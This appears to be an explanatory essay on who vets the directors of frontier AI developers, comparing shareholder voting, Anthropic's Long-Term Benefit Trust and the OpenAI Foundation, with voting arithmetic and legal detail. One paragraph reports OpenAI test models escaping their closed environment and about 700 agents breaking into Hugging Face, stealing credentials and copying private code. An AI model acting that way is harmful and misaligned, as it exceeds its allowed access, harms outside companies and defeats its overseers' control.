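# Who should vet directors of frontier AI developers

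## What vetting a director means and who does it now

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Each has a board of directors, a small group that oversees the managers and has final responsibility for the company. Vetting a director means judging whether a particular person is fit to serve on that board, either before or after they join it. The gatekeeper is the body that makes the final decision.

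Several bodies could vet directors: the shareholders, a trust that guards the company's mission, a nonprofit parent, a licensing regulator, or the company itself under a duty to publish its reasons. Shareholders are the usual choice, but two developers have already moved away from it. Anthropic lets a trust with no financial stake fill most of its board seats. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, fills every seat on OpenAI's commercial board.

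### What a board does and whom it answers to

When Anthropic publicly explained its trust in 2023, it said that a board selects and oversees the leadership team, above all the chief executive, and that those executives hire and manage everyone else. Directors therefore seldom work on the product directly. Their power shows on rare occasions, as in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for a reversal, and Altman returned four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors behind the dismissal then left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety.

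By default, directors answer only to stockholders, who elect them, can remove them, and can sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act with loyalty and care towards those they serve. Many directors also take part of their pay in shares. Anthropic argued that this arrangement works tolerably when the people a company affects can bargain with it, as customers, workers and suppliers do. The general public has no contract or price to negotiate. Anthropic put AI in the same class as polluting factories, banks whose failure would spread, and weapons makers, all of which can seriously harm people who have no dealings with them. Anthropic was defending its own governance design, but the reasoning is ordinary economics and doesn't depend on trusting the company.

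The argument gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a separate company that runs an open-source AI platform. About 700 AI agents took part, running code on Hugging Face's production servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that tracks OpenAI's promises to state authorities, pieced together the events before the break-in. Agents crashed an internal OpenAI server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed the same kind of testing on July 7.

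Employees made those decisions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any director heard of them in time. But directors choose the executives who set such priorities, and some directors can step in themselves. Zico Kolter chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures or halt a model release. He testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. Different directors might have requested more delays or none.

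Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to widen what their directors may consider by organizing as public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it materially affects. OpenAI has run its business through OpenAI Group PBC since it restructured in October 2025. Anthropic has pointed out that this legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests but gives the public no way to make them do so. Two PBCs with the same purpose in their charters can behave quite differently if different people pick their boards.

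### Five powers over a board seat

Talk of who "controls" a board tends to run together five separate powers.

- To nominate is to put a name forward. A candidate whom nobody proposes never reaches the other stages.
- To vet is to judge the person's fitness, which means checking the record, asking about conflicts of interest and forming a view.
- To elect is to put the person on the board. Where one body fills the seat without a ballot, the usual word is appoint.
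- To approve is to give a consent without which the election has no effect. An approver cannot choose a director, only block one.
- To remove is to end a director's service early.

David Vélez, one of two people who joined both OpenAI boards after the restructuring, is an example of how these can be split among different bodies. Only the Foundation's board could appoint Vélez to the company's board. The company has its own nominating committee, which must consist of independent directors. The company's board, made up of Vélez's own colleagues, decides whether Vélez counts as independent. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. The Foundation can remove Vélez, and so can the company's shareholders by a two-thirds vote. No public official had to consent to the appointment.

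The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint company directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The absence of "sole" leaves room for a shareholder vote on removal, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) found in the company's corporate filings. OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's public account of its governance, correctly says that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but it doesn't mention the shareholder vote.

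### Fitness

A fit director needs competence, integrity, independence and available time. Competence at a frontier developer can mean technical knowledge of AI or experience of running a large, dangerous operation under supervision. Anthropic introduced one of its directors, Vas Narasimhan, as a physician-scientist who had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Integrity is the hardest of the four to document, and gatekeepers mostly infer it from a person's career. Independence means having no ties that could bias a director's judgment. California's agreement with OpenAI rules out employees, managers and anyone with a compromising relationship or interest. Time is easy to overlook. Narasimhan is also chief executive of Novartis, and Not For Private Gain questions whether a safety committee made up entirely of part-time directors can keep up with OpenAI's incidents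 without its own staff. These qualities can conflict, since the people who know the industry best often have money or friends in it, and a sitting chief executive has experience but little free time.

How much weight each quality gets depends on who vets the director. An investor will probably accept a commercial tie that a charity regulator would not. Choosing who does the vetting therefore partly sets the standard, even when everyone agrees on which qualities matter.

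### Who holds each power in late 2026

The table compares the two unusual arrangements with the default for a listed company. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) are stock corporations, so the default column is their starting point, before counting any special voting shares their founders hold.

| Power | Default for a listed company | Anthropic | OpenAI Group PBC |
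| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominate | A board committee of independent directors | A board committee that includes the company's president | A board committee of independent directors |
| Vet | The committee, then stockholders as they vote | The trustees for the seats they fill; the committee and stockholders for the rest | The Foundation's board as it appoints; the company's board on independence |
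| Elect | Stockholders | The trust for four of seven seats; stockholders for three, with the co-founders casting 50.1% of the votes | The Foundation's board, for every seat |
| Approve | Nobody | No outside approver known | Nobody |
| Remove | Stockholders | The trust for its own directors; stockholders for the rest | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholder votes, which can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |

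The row on vetting is partly inference. A body that fills a seat must form some view of the person, but it can do so without a stated procedure that includes criteria and a record. California's agreement with OpenAI, for example, sets out no procedure for judging a nominee on anything other than independence.

According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its share offering that November, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. The Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, holds 50.1% of the votes for the other seats. Citing the original filing, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that people who bought shares in the offering can vote for those seats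 but generally cannot change the result. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

*Who controls powerful AI?*, written by Reuters reporters and published by KSL, describes how Anthropic put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on its nominating committee. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. The trust's power to elect directors is meant to keep the board independent of investors, but it also allowed an executive to help choose the candidates.

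Leaving a seat empty is also a use of the power to elect. In early October 2026, before the share offering, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out which body had elected each director. Ordinary shareholders had elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. loops inferred by elimination that it had also elected the former White House official Chris Liddell, which Anthropic had not announced. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others, and the rules at the time let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, break a tie. The trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board but did not have one during those five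 months.

At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the company's board, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so the two groups are mostly the same people. Delaware, where both are incorporated, asked for some separation. The terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year. Kolter was one from the start. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

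### What the law requires

In October 2025, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would not block its restructuring. These agreements are the closest thing to public control over a frontier developer's board. The California agreement does not give the Attorney General the power to approve, or even interview, nominees. It requires a majority of independent directors and annual training for people who sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. It also protects the Foundation's role in choosing directors, because the Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, including any charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint them. Delaware's Attorney General also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

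Notice is weaker than approval, but the two offices have some authority to act on it. They supervise charities, and the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to its mission and to the public. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could therefore intervene, in principle, if those directors appointed people to the company's board who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. Such a case would come after the fact, and the state would have to show a breach of duty, whereas an approver in the sense used above could decline an appointment without showing one.

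Laws written for AI also apply to developers. OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and with the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act, and it faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the framework. That duty concerns safety procedures, and there is only indirect evidence on whether either text also gives an official a say over directors. When Not For Private Gain objected to the customer ties of Vélez and of Robin Vince, the other new director, it had good reason to invoke an approval power if one existed. It asked OpenAI to explain how it judges independence, and asked the attorneys general to note the answer. This suggests, but does not prove, that neither SB 53 nor the Code requires an official to approve directors. It is not evidence about New York's RAISE Act or the rest of the EU AI Act.

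### Three tests for a gatekeeper

Any of the five candidates for the vetting role could pick good directors under favorable conditions. It is harder to judge how well each would resist someone with a reason to influence its choices, and we can assess that by asking three questions.

- Can politicians misuse the power? An official who may refuse a director for being unfit may also refuse one for being unfriendly. Government ties need not come through a licence, either: Christiano kept a post as adviser at a US government AI centre on joining the Foundation's board, and undertook to stay out of the centre's OpenAI work and its model evaluations.
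- Can insiders capture it? Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of the LTBT, and the trustees were to elect their own successors. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five such people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".
- Can outsiders check it? Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, put the difficulty to Stokel-Walker plainly: companies like OpenAI do not have to make very much public, so it is hard to know how well anyone governs them.

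## Shareholders as the gatekeeper

Shareholders are the default gatekeeper in American company law, but they rarely choose between candidates. The board nominates one person for each seat, and shareholders vote on those nominees at the annual meeting.

### From candidate to director

Meta follows the usual steps. Its *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their May meeting, describes a committee of four independent directors with sole authority to recommend nominees. Directors, managers and shareholders may suggest people to the committee. The full board makes the nominations but can choose only people the committee has recommended. In 2026 the board nominated twelve people for twelve seats, all of them already directors.

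The proxy statement is also the main public record of the vetting. It lists each nominee's career, other directorships and committee posts, with a sentence or two on why the board wants the person. It also discloses business ties. Meta's proxy statement, for example, reported that the company paid about $2.3 billion in 2025 to Broadcom, the chip company run by Hock Tan, who left Meta's board in May. The board concluded that this did not interfere with Tan's independent judgment, but shareholders who doubt that can take the amount into account.

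Shareholders' influence over who joins the board depends on how votes are counted. Meta uses plurality voting, in which the nominees with the most votes win. With twelve nominees for twelve seats, one vote each would be enough. Shareholders can withhold their votes, but Meta tells them that this "has no effect on the outcome". Under the stricter majority standard, which other companies use, a nominee needs more than half the votes cast.

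Shareholders get a real choice only when one of them nominates rival candidates and campaigns for them. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) counts 36 such contests in the first half of 2026 across the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US listed companies. Only two were at companies in the S&P 500, an index of the very largest companies. Four of the 36 challengers wanted control of the board, and the rest wanted some of the seats.

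### The case for leaving it to the owners

Shareholders have their own money at stake. If directors hire a reckless chief executive and the company fails, creditors get paid first and shareholders get what is left, which may be nothing. Shareholders therefore have a reason to care about a director's competence that a salaried official or a trustee with no stake may lack.

Shareholders can also vote in a different board or bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. No official or unelected trustee has to approve the shareholders' choice of directors, so a politician who dislikes a nominee has no formal way to block them.

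The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX from an association of pension funds and other asset owners, adds the condition that votes should match money invested. The association's reason is that a single class of voting stock keeps the board accountable to all the owners. Much of the case for shareholders depends on this condition, which the association adopted as its first policy in 1985.

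### How often directors lose

Marchis-Mouren and Lapore put average support for Russell 3000 nominees at just over 95% in the first half of 2026. Fifty directors got less than half the vote, down from 57 a year earlier and 64 in 2024. More than 2,100 companies in the index held votes on executive pay in those months. If each of them nominated at least five directors, fewer than one nominee in 200 got less than half the vote.

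Many directors who fail to win majority support keep their seats. Kumar and McGowan (2026), in *Director Elections*, found that 25 nominees received less than 50% support between January 1 and May 15. Only ten of them, all at companies with a majority voting standard, failed to win election.

Those totals could mean that shareholders are approving nominees with little scrutiny, or that committees are dropping anyone likely to draw opposition before the ballot goes out. Vote counts can't show which is true because they don't include the candidates a committee turned down. Some investors may hold nominating committees responsible for their choices, since the chairs of those committees averaged 90.9% support, the lowest figure for the chairs of the three main board committees.

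### What large investors examine

Few investors can study thousands of nominees. Index funds, which own every company in a market index, have teams that vote on their behalf. Many institutions also buy recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis. According to Kumar and McGowan, investors and advisers look for:

- too many other board seats, or poor attendance;
- a lack of independence, in the director or on the board's committees;
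- rules that weaken shareholders, such as staggered terms that put only part of the board up for election each year;
- a failure to respond to earlier protest votes.

Investors also ask whether the board has the right mix of people for the company's strategy and how it will oversee material risks. Of the four qualities that make up fitness, their list of questions covers independence and time well, because board seats and missed meetings are easy to count. It covers competence more loosely and integrity hardly at all. An investor could ask under "material risks" whether a nominee understands how a frontier model might fail, but the list doesn't require it.

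Proxy advisers' views seem to matter. *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), a review by the law firm Cooley, found that ISS recommendations were associated with sharp differences in voting results, though ISS may be flagging weaknesses that investors would have noticed anyway. Nominees will probably also face more evaluators who agree less on the standard. From 2027, Glass Lewis plans to tailor its recommendations to each client instead of basing them on one house policy. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have each split the voting for their index funds from the voting for their actively managed funds, and the separate teams may not share information.

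### How a minority outvotes everyone else

Meta has two kinds of share. On April 1, 2026 there were 2,196,045,588 Class A shares with one vote each and 342,377,716 Class B shares with ten votes each, which makes 5,619,822,748 votes in all. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, held 341,823,978 of the Class B shares and 639,347 of the Class A:

(341,823,978 × 10) + 639,347 = 3,418,879,127 votes, or 60.8% of the total.

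The same holding is only 13.5% of Meta's shares. BlackRock's funds own about 6.2% of the shares and have 2.8% of the votes.

Suppose one person owns a fraction *b* of a company's equity, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares. That person has 10*b* / (10*b* + 1 − *b*) of the votes, which is a majority when *b* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1% of the equity.

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows the effect in the voting results from its shareholder meeting. Zuckerberg probably cast every vote as the board recommended, though his votes are not public. If he did, subtracting them shows how everyone else voted.

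| Item, May 2026 | Reported support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-elect John Elkann | 82.7% | 44.6% |
| Re-elect Peggy Alford, chair of the nominating committee | 86.4% | 56.3% |
| Proposal against unequal voting shares | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment for AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

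Outside shareholders appear to have vetted the nominees. Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor and chairs both Stellantis and Ferrari, was one of two directors who attended less than 75% of their meetings in 2025. The other, Dana White, got 72.5% support on the recalculated figures. Andrew Houston and Tony Xu attended regularly but sat on the nominating committee, and each got between 71% and 72%. Elkann, who had missed meetings and also sat on that committee, lost about as much support as White and Xu combined. Shareholders may have had other reasons, but the pattern closely matches Kumar and McGowan's list.

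Elkann kept the seat, and under plurality voting would have kept it even without Zuckerberg's support. Zuckerberg's votes matter more for preventing a rival slate from winning and blocking any change he opposes to the voting rules. They also defeated the request to publish results by share class, so outsiders must still work out how the other shareholders voted.

### What a controlled company may skip

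Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and independent committees for nominations and pay. It waives all three requirements for a "controlled company", meaning one where a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors, presumably because a majority owner can protect its own interests. But if some shares carry ten votes each, the controlling holder may own only a small part of the company.

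Meta qualifies for the waiver but has chosen to keep a mostly independent board and an independent nominating committee, a choice it could reverse. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to use the exemptions from the start. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus from June, put Elon Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%. Musk's Class B shares also let him elect a majority of the board in a separate vote, and the Council of Institutional Investors pointed out that this right lasts as long as a single Class B share exists. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive. Fund overseers noted in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that he could therefore be removed from those jobs only if he voted for it himself.

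SpaceX has also weakened shareholders' right to sue. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, describes bylaws that send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback, and bar class actions in any forum. Courts have not yet ruled on whether all of these provisions are enforceable. The Council of Institutional Investors also objected to a rule that limits derivative suits to holders of at least 3% of the company, which is about $53 billion of stock at the offering's valuation of $1.77 trillion. Meta's shareholders have more protection on one point, because Meta is a Delaware corporation and Delaware prohibits companies from forcing internal corporate claims into arbitration.

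Founders' control has serious defenders. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, credits Alphabet's founders with using it to fund decade-long bets that paid off, but acknowledges many cases in which it entrenched failure. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies that went public with unequal shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. In its *Pre-declaration* (2026) explaining its votes at Meta, the pension investor Railpen cites research that any early advantage fades rapidly. These findings could both be right, since Ritter's figures cover only three years. But the arguments for founders' control defend founders as managers who make money for other shareholders, and don't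 address who should judge the directors meant to oversee them.

### Harm that falls on other people

The main objection to relying on shareholders is that they can lose only their stake, while an AI accident could harm the public far beyond the value of that stake. This objection is behind Anthropic's comparison with polluting factories, and restoring equal votes would not resolve it.

Shareholders can expect to profit from a release that is a bad bet for society, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. For example, a hypothetical developer worth $1 trillion could release a model that has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and bankrupting the company. Its shareholders would expect to gain $49.5 billion and lose $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), for a net gain of $39.5 billion. Directors who serve those shareholders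 faithfully would therefore approve the release, even though the expected damage across everyone affected is $100 billion.

Defenders of shareholder voting reply that most large investors own more than one company. A pension fund with shares across the whole market also owns part of the hospitals, banks and manufacturers that an accident would hurt, so it has a financial reason to want careful directors. Part of this premise looks sound, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicts that most institutional investors "will effectively index" the big AI companies by holding shares in all of them.

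The strength of the reply depends on who bears the damage. In the example, investors who own the same fraction of every listed company would oppose the release only if listed companies, including the developer, bore more than 49.5% of the $10 trillion. Deaths, damage to public services and losses to people who own no shares barely affect a portfolio's value. The example also leaves out that a fund owning the developers, their chip suppliers and their cloud providers collects more of the gains from developing AI quickly.

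Voting records give the reply little support. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that proposals in 2026 for new oversight structures or broader responsible AI governance generally got between 0% and 4% of the vote, if they reached a vote at all. Proposals on AI's use of water and energy, its effect on climate commitments and its data practices got 10% to 22%. At Meta, outside shareholders were much more willing to defend their own rights than to ask about effects on others. They gave 85.2% of their votes to the proposal against unequal voting rights, but only 32.9% and 21.3% to the two AI proposals.

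This is weak evidence. The Meta proposals concerned data and privacy, not catastrophic accidents, and an investor may reject a clumsy proposal while pressing the same point in private. The stated policies of large asset managers are stronger evidence. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore report that these policies now give more weight to financial materiality and each company's circumstances. A diversified owner acting as the reply assumes would instead hold directors responsible for risks that their company imposes on the rest of the portfolio.

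Even a fund that vetted directors would lack the votes to block one at Meta, Anthropic or SpaceX. Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta. At Anthropic, the Founder LLC outvotes all other holders on the seats that the trust does not fill. At SpaceX, all other shareholders together could not fill one seat against Musk's wishes.

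## Anthropic's mission trust as the gatekeeper

A shareholder who would profit from a reckless release has little reason to choose directors who would stop it. Anthropic responded by letting people who can't profit from such a release choose most of its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single share with no claim on the company's earnings, and its trustees use that share to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

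### The case for trustees with no stake

In 2023, Anthropic presented the trust as a way to make directors less dependent on stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation may put public safety ahead of profit, but they would then face re-election by the stockholders whose profits they had given up. Anthropic wanted someone other than those stockholders to vote on directors. It called the trust "a different kind of stockholder", gave it the same purpose as the company, and expected most directors to answer to it as well as to ordinary stockholders.

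Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain its legal form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts benefit particular people, such as the children of the person who set them up. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law permits, and its trustees must pursue a stated aim. They must use their powers so that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Trustees who chose directors purely to please investors would breach that duty. The company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough can enforce it. Morley and colleagues name nobody who could enforce it for the general public, although Anthropic built the trust with the public in mind.

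In the example of the $1 trillion developer, a trustee would receive none of the shareholders' expected gain, so they would have no financial reason to prefer directors who would approve the dangerous release. But unlike a shareholder, a trustee also loses no money by choosing a careless director. Other things have to keep trustees diligent, mainly their legal duty, their reputations and their one-year terms, which require the other trustees to reconsider each of them every year.

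Anthropic expected the trust to deal with rare, high-stakes questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them. It did not expect the trust to interfere in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Even on the high-stakes questions, the trustees can advise but can't give orders, so they have to rely on the directors they elect to act. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the share offering documents expressly deny the trustees authority over management or strategy.

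The trustees have some help in judging how those directors perform. Morley and colleagues describe a broad right to request information and resources from the company, which may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain major steps. Examples that loops took from the company's charter in October 2026 include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. A warning gives the trustees time to press their directors to object, or to replace those directors.

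### From one seat in five to four in seven

The trust first appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021 as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. It then created a class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone.

The board had five seats at the time. Morley and colleagues describe a schedule under which the trust would fill one of them, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It said it was going slowly because it might need to correct an untested structure, and because a young company works better with few parties involved, while the potential for harm to outsiders grows with the company. It also created a board seat for its more recent investors,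 so that their views would be directly represented "into the future".

By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the trust controlled four of them. The share offering then changed who controlled the other three. Anthropic closed the offering on November 20, after selling 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Each Class A share carries one vote, but three other classes carry special voting powers and no right to profits.

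The trust holds Anthropic's Class T stock, which now consists of a single share. The share lets the trust elect and remove four directors but carries no vote on general stockholder business. Lichtenberg notes that it has no expiry date.

**Class F** is also a single share, owned by the Founder LLC. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the share, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) observed in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes follow those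 of Class A holders.

Employees other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which under the registration statement can vote "only on certain limited matters". Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections. Reuters, relying on reporting by The Information, described planned employee shares that would break ties on some corporate issues (*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, Business Standard, 2026). Neither description is precise, which matters because employees may have a say in whether the trust keeps its powers.

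The new structure has no investor seat like the one Anthropic created in 2023. The founders' 50.1% lets them decide all three seats outside the trust's control, so the trust and the Founder LLC can together fill the whole board. The founders could also keep this power after giving up most of their financial interest. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote.

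On paper, the trust has the stronger position on the board. If a board majority can dismiss the chief executive, as is normal, four directors elected by the trust could remove Dario Amodei even if the other three objected. At SpaceX, by contrast, nobody can remove Elon Musk as chief executive unless he votes for it.

The trust may matter more as the founders leave. Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Ordinary stockholders would then presumably fill the three seats the founders now control, while the trust would keep its four. KSL adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to replace many directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage.

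### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust's control over appointments is only as secure as the rules for changing it. Anthropic wanted those rules to be hard to evade but flexible enough to correct mistakes, because few people get such a structure right the first time. Its 2023 design therefore included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats.

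| Period | Changes with the trustees' consent | Changes without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 design | Trustees and stockholders together, or trustees and directors until the trust can elect a majority of the board | A supermajority of stockholders, growing over time |
| October 2026, before the offering | To turn Class T into ordinary stock: the trust and supermajorities of several share classes | No route in the charter; reports put the stockholder supermajority at 85% |
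| After the offering | Substantial agreement among several parties, in Stokel-Walker's summary | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Critics objected to the failsafe from early on. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. The trust exists to act against people with a great deal of money at stake, and those people could end it. An academic paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, though not because Anthropic had resolved the tension underlying both. According to Fortune, the one key difference between the two is that an investor supermajority can end Anthropic's trust.

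Anthropic has a reasonable defence of the failsafe. Without some override, five trustees who choose their own successors would control the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and the arrangement would depend entirely on their character, because nobody could correct them if they chose badly. But the design of the override also matters, including who can vote and how large a majority they need. If a modest majority of investors could overrule the trustees, the trustees would hold their power only while investors approved of their choices.

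The 85% threshold would have been hard to reach. loops found no provision in the company's charter that let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such rule had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. But whatever the threshold was before the offering, the Class F share changed its effect.

Suppose an override still needed 85% of all votes and the founders' 50.1% counted towards it. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from the Class A holders, who have 49.9 in total:

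34.9 ÷ 49.9 = 69.9%

To reach 85%, the founders would therefore need about 70% of the Class A votes, including those on their own Class A shares, of which they have about 240 million each. Outside investors couldn't reach even half without the founders. The offering would have prevented outside investors from overruling the trust on their own, while the founders would have needed many outside votes to do so.

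Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement implies a weaker safeguard. He says the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the trust, which suggests that they would not need outside investors. Under an unchanged 85% rule, that would be true only if founders and employees together held about 70% of the Class A votes, which seems unlikely after so many rounds of outside investment. More plausibly, the new rules give Class E stock a vote on changes to the trust, so that employees take the place of the old supermajority. This is an inference, but it would fit Popular AI's account of Class E as carrying a vote on specified protections.

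These accounts don't establish what vote an override has required since the offering. The authoritative documents are the trust agreement and the charter that took effect with the offering, and neither the 2023 description nor the 85% figure can safely replace them. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the structure as very difficult because several parties must agree. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading if the founders and the employees count as separate parties, but it suggests stronger protection.

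If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's security depends heavily on Anthropic's staff. Employees could be a check on the founders, since they know the company well and many could recognize a bad reason for removing the trustees. The one comparable episode is discouraging, though, because OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, but nobody knows how they would vote if the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei.

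Formal rules may also matter less than pressure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* remarks that power at OpenAI turned out to be distributed differently in practice than on paper. Directors elected by the trust could face mass resignations or a falling share price long before anyone called a vote on the trust itself. The trustees can't ensure that directors will resist such pressure, though they can remove those who give in.

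The Class T share could end up with someone who has no commitment to Anthropic's mission, a possibility the founders seem to have anticipated. According to Reuters' account of the registration statement, published by KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions would limit what the directors could lawfully do, but the new holder would still choose a majority of the board.

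### The directors it has chosen

The trust has chosen four directors, if the usual attribution of Chris Liddell's seat is correct.

| Director | Joined | Background | Basis for crediting the trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | 2024 | Co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent | Anthropic's announcement |
| Reed Hastings | 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | Anthropic's announcement |
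| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former White House official | Inference by outsiders |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Physician and chief executive of Novartis | Anthropic's announcement |

The trust was slow to start. Its predecessor had been due to elect a director in 2023, but Kreps did not join the board until 2024. On April 14, 2026, when Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board. This was well before the four-year limit for reaching a majority, which Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust's appointments, puts at September 2027.

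That majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on May 22, and the trust had not filled the seat by October 7, when loops urged it to do so. loops presumed Kreps had left because of a conflict of interest, which is plausible for the head of a software company but unconfirmed. The trust needs no ballot or outside approval to fill its seats, so the delay was largely within its control.

The trustees may have had trouble finding the right person, or may have lacked the time to look. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive, and two of its five seats were then empty until October. Careful searches are also slow. Anthropic's board spent a year finding the first trustees.

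It is less clear whether the trust appointed Liddell. Anthropic's February announcement did not mention the trust. In April, a majority of the seven-member board required four directors, but only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan had been publicly identified as the trust's appointees. Kingston first assumed that Liddell was the fourth, but another forum user, Zach Stein-Perlman, persuaded Kingston that Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei, its president.

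In October, loops arrived back at Liddell by process of elimination. This argument is stronger than Kingston's guess because it starts from the charter's division of seats. But the charter shows how many seats each group can fill without identifying who holds them, so loops still had to assume that both Amodeis held common stockholders' seats.

Who held the fourth seat matters for judging the trust's independence in April. If it was Liddell, the trust had appointed four directors from outside the company's management. If it was Daniela Amodei, the majority that Anthropic announced included one of the executives the board is supposed to oversee.

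Outsiders know little about how the trustees choose directors. Anthropic's announcements mostly describe a new director's career. They don't reveal whom else the trustees considered, what they asked, or what would have ruled a candidate out. loops found references to a Voting Agreement that includes the trust. It was not public in early October, and loops thought it might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

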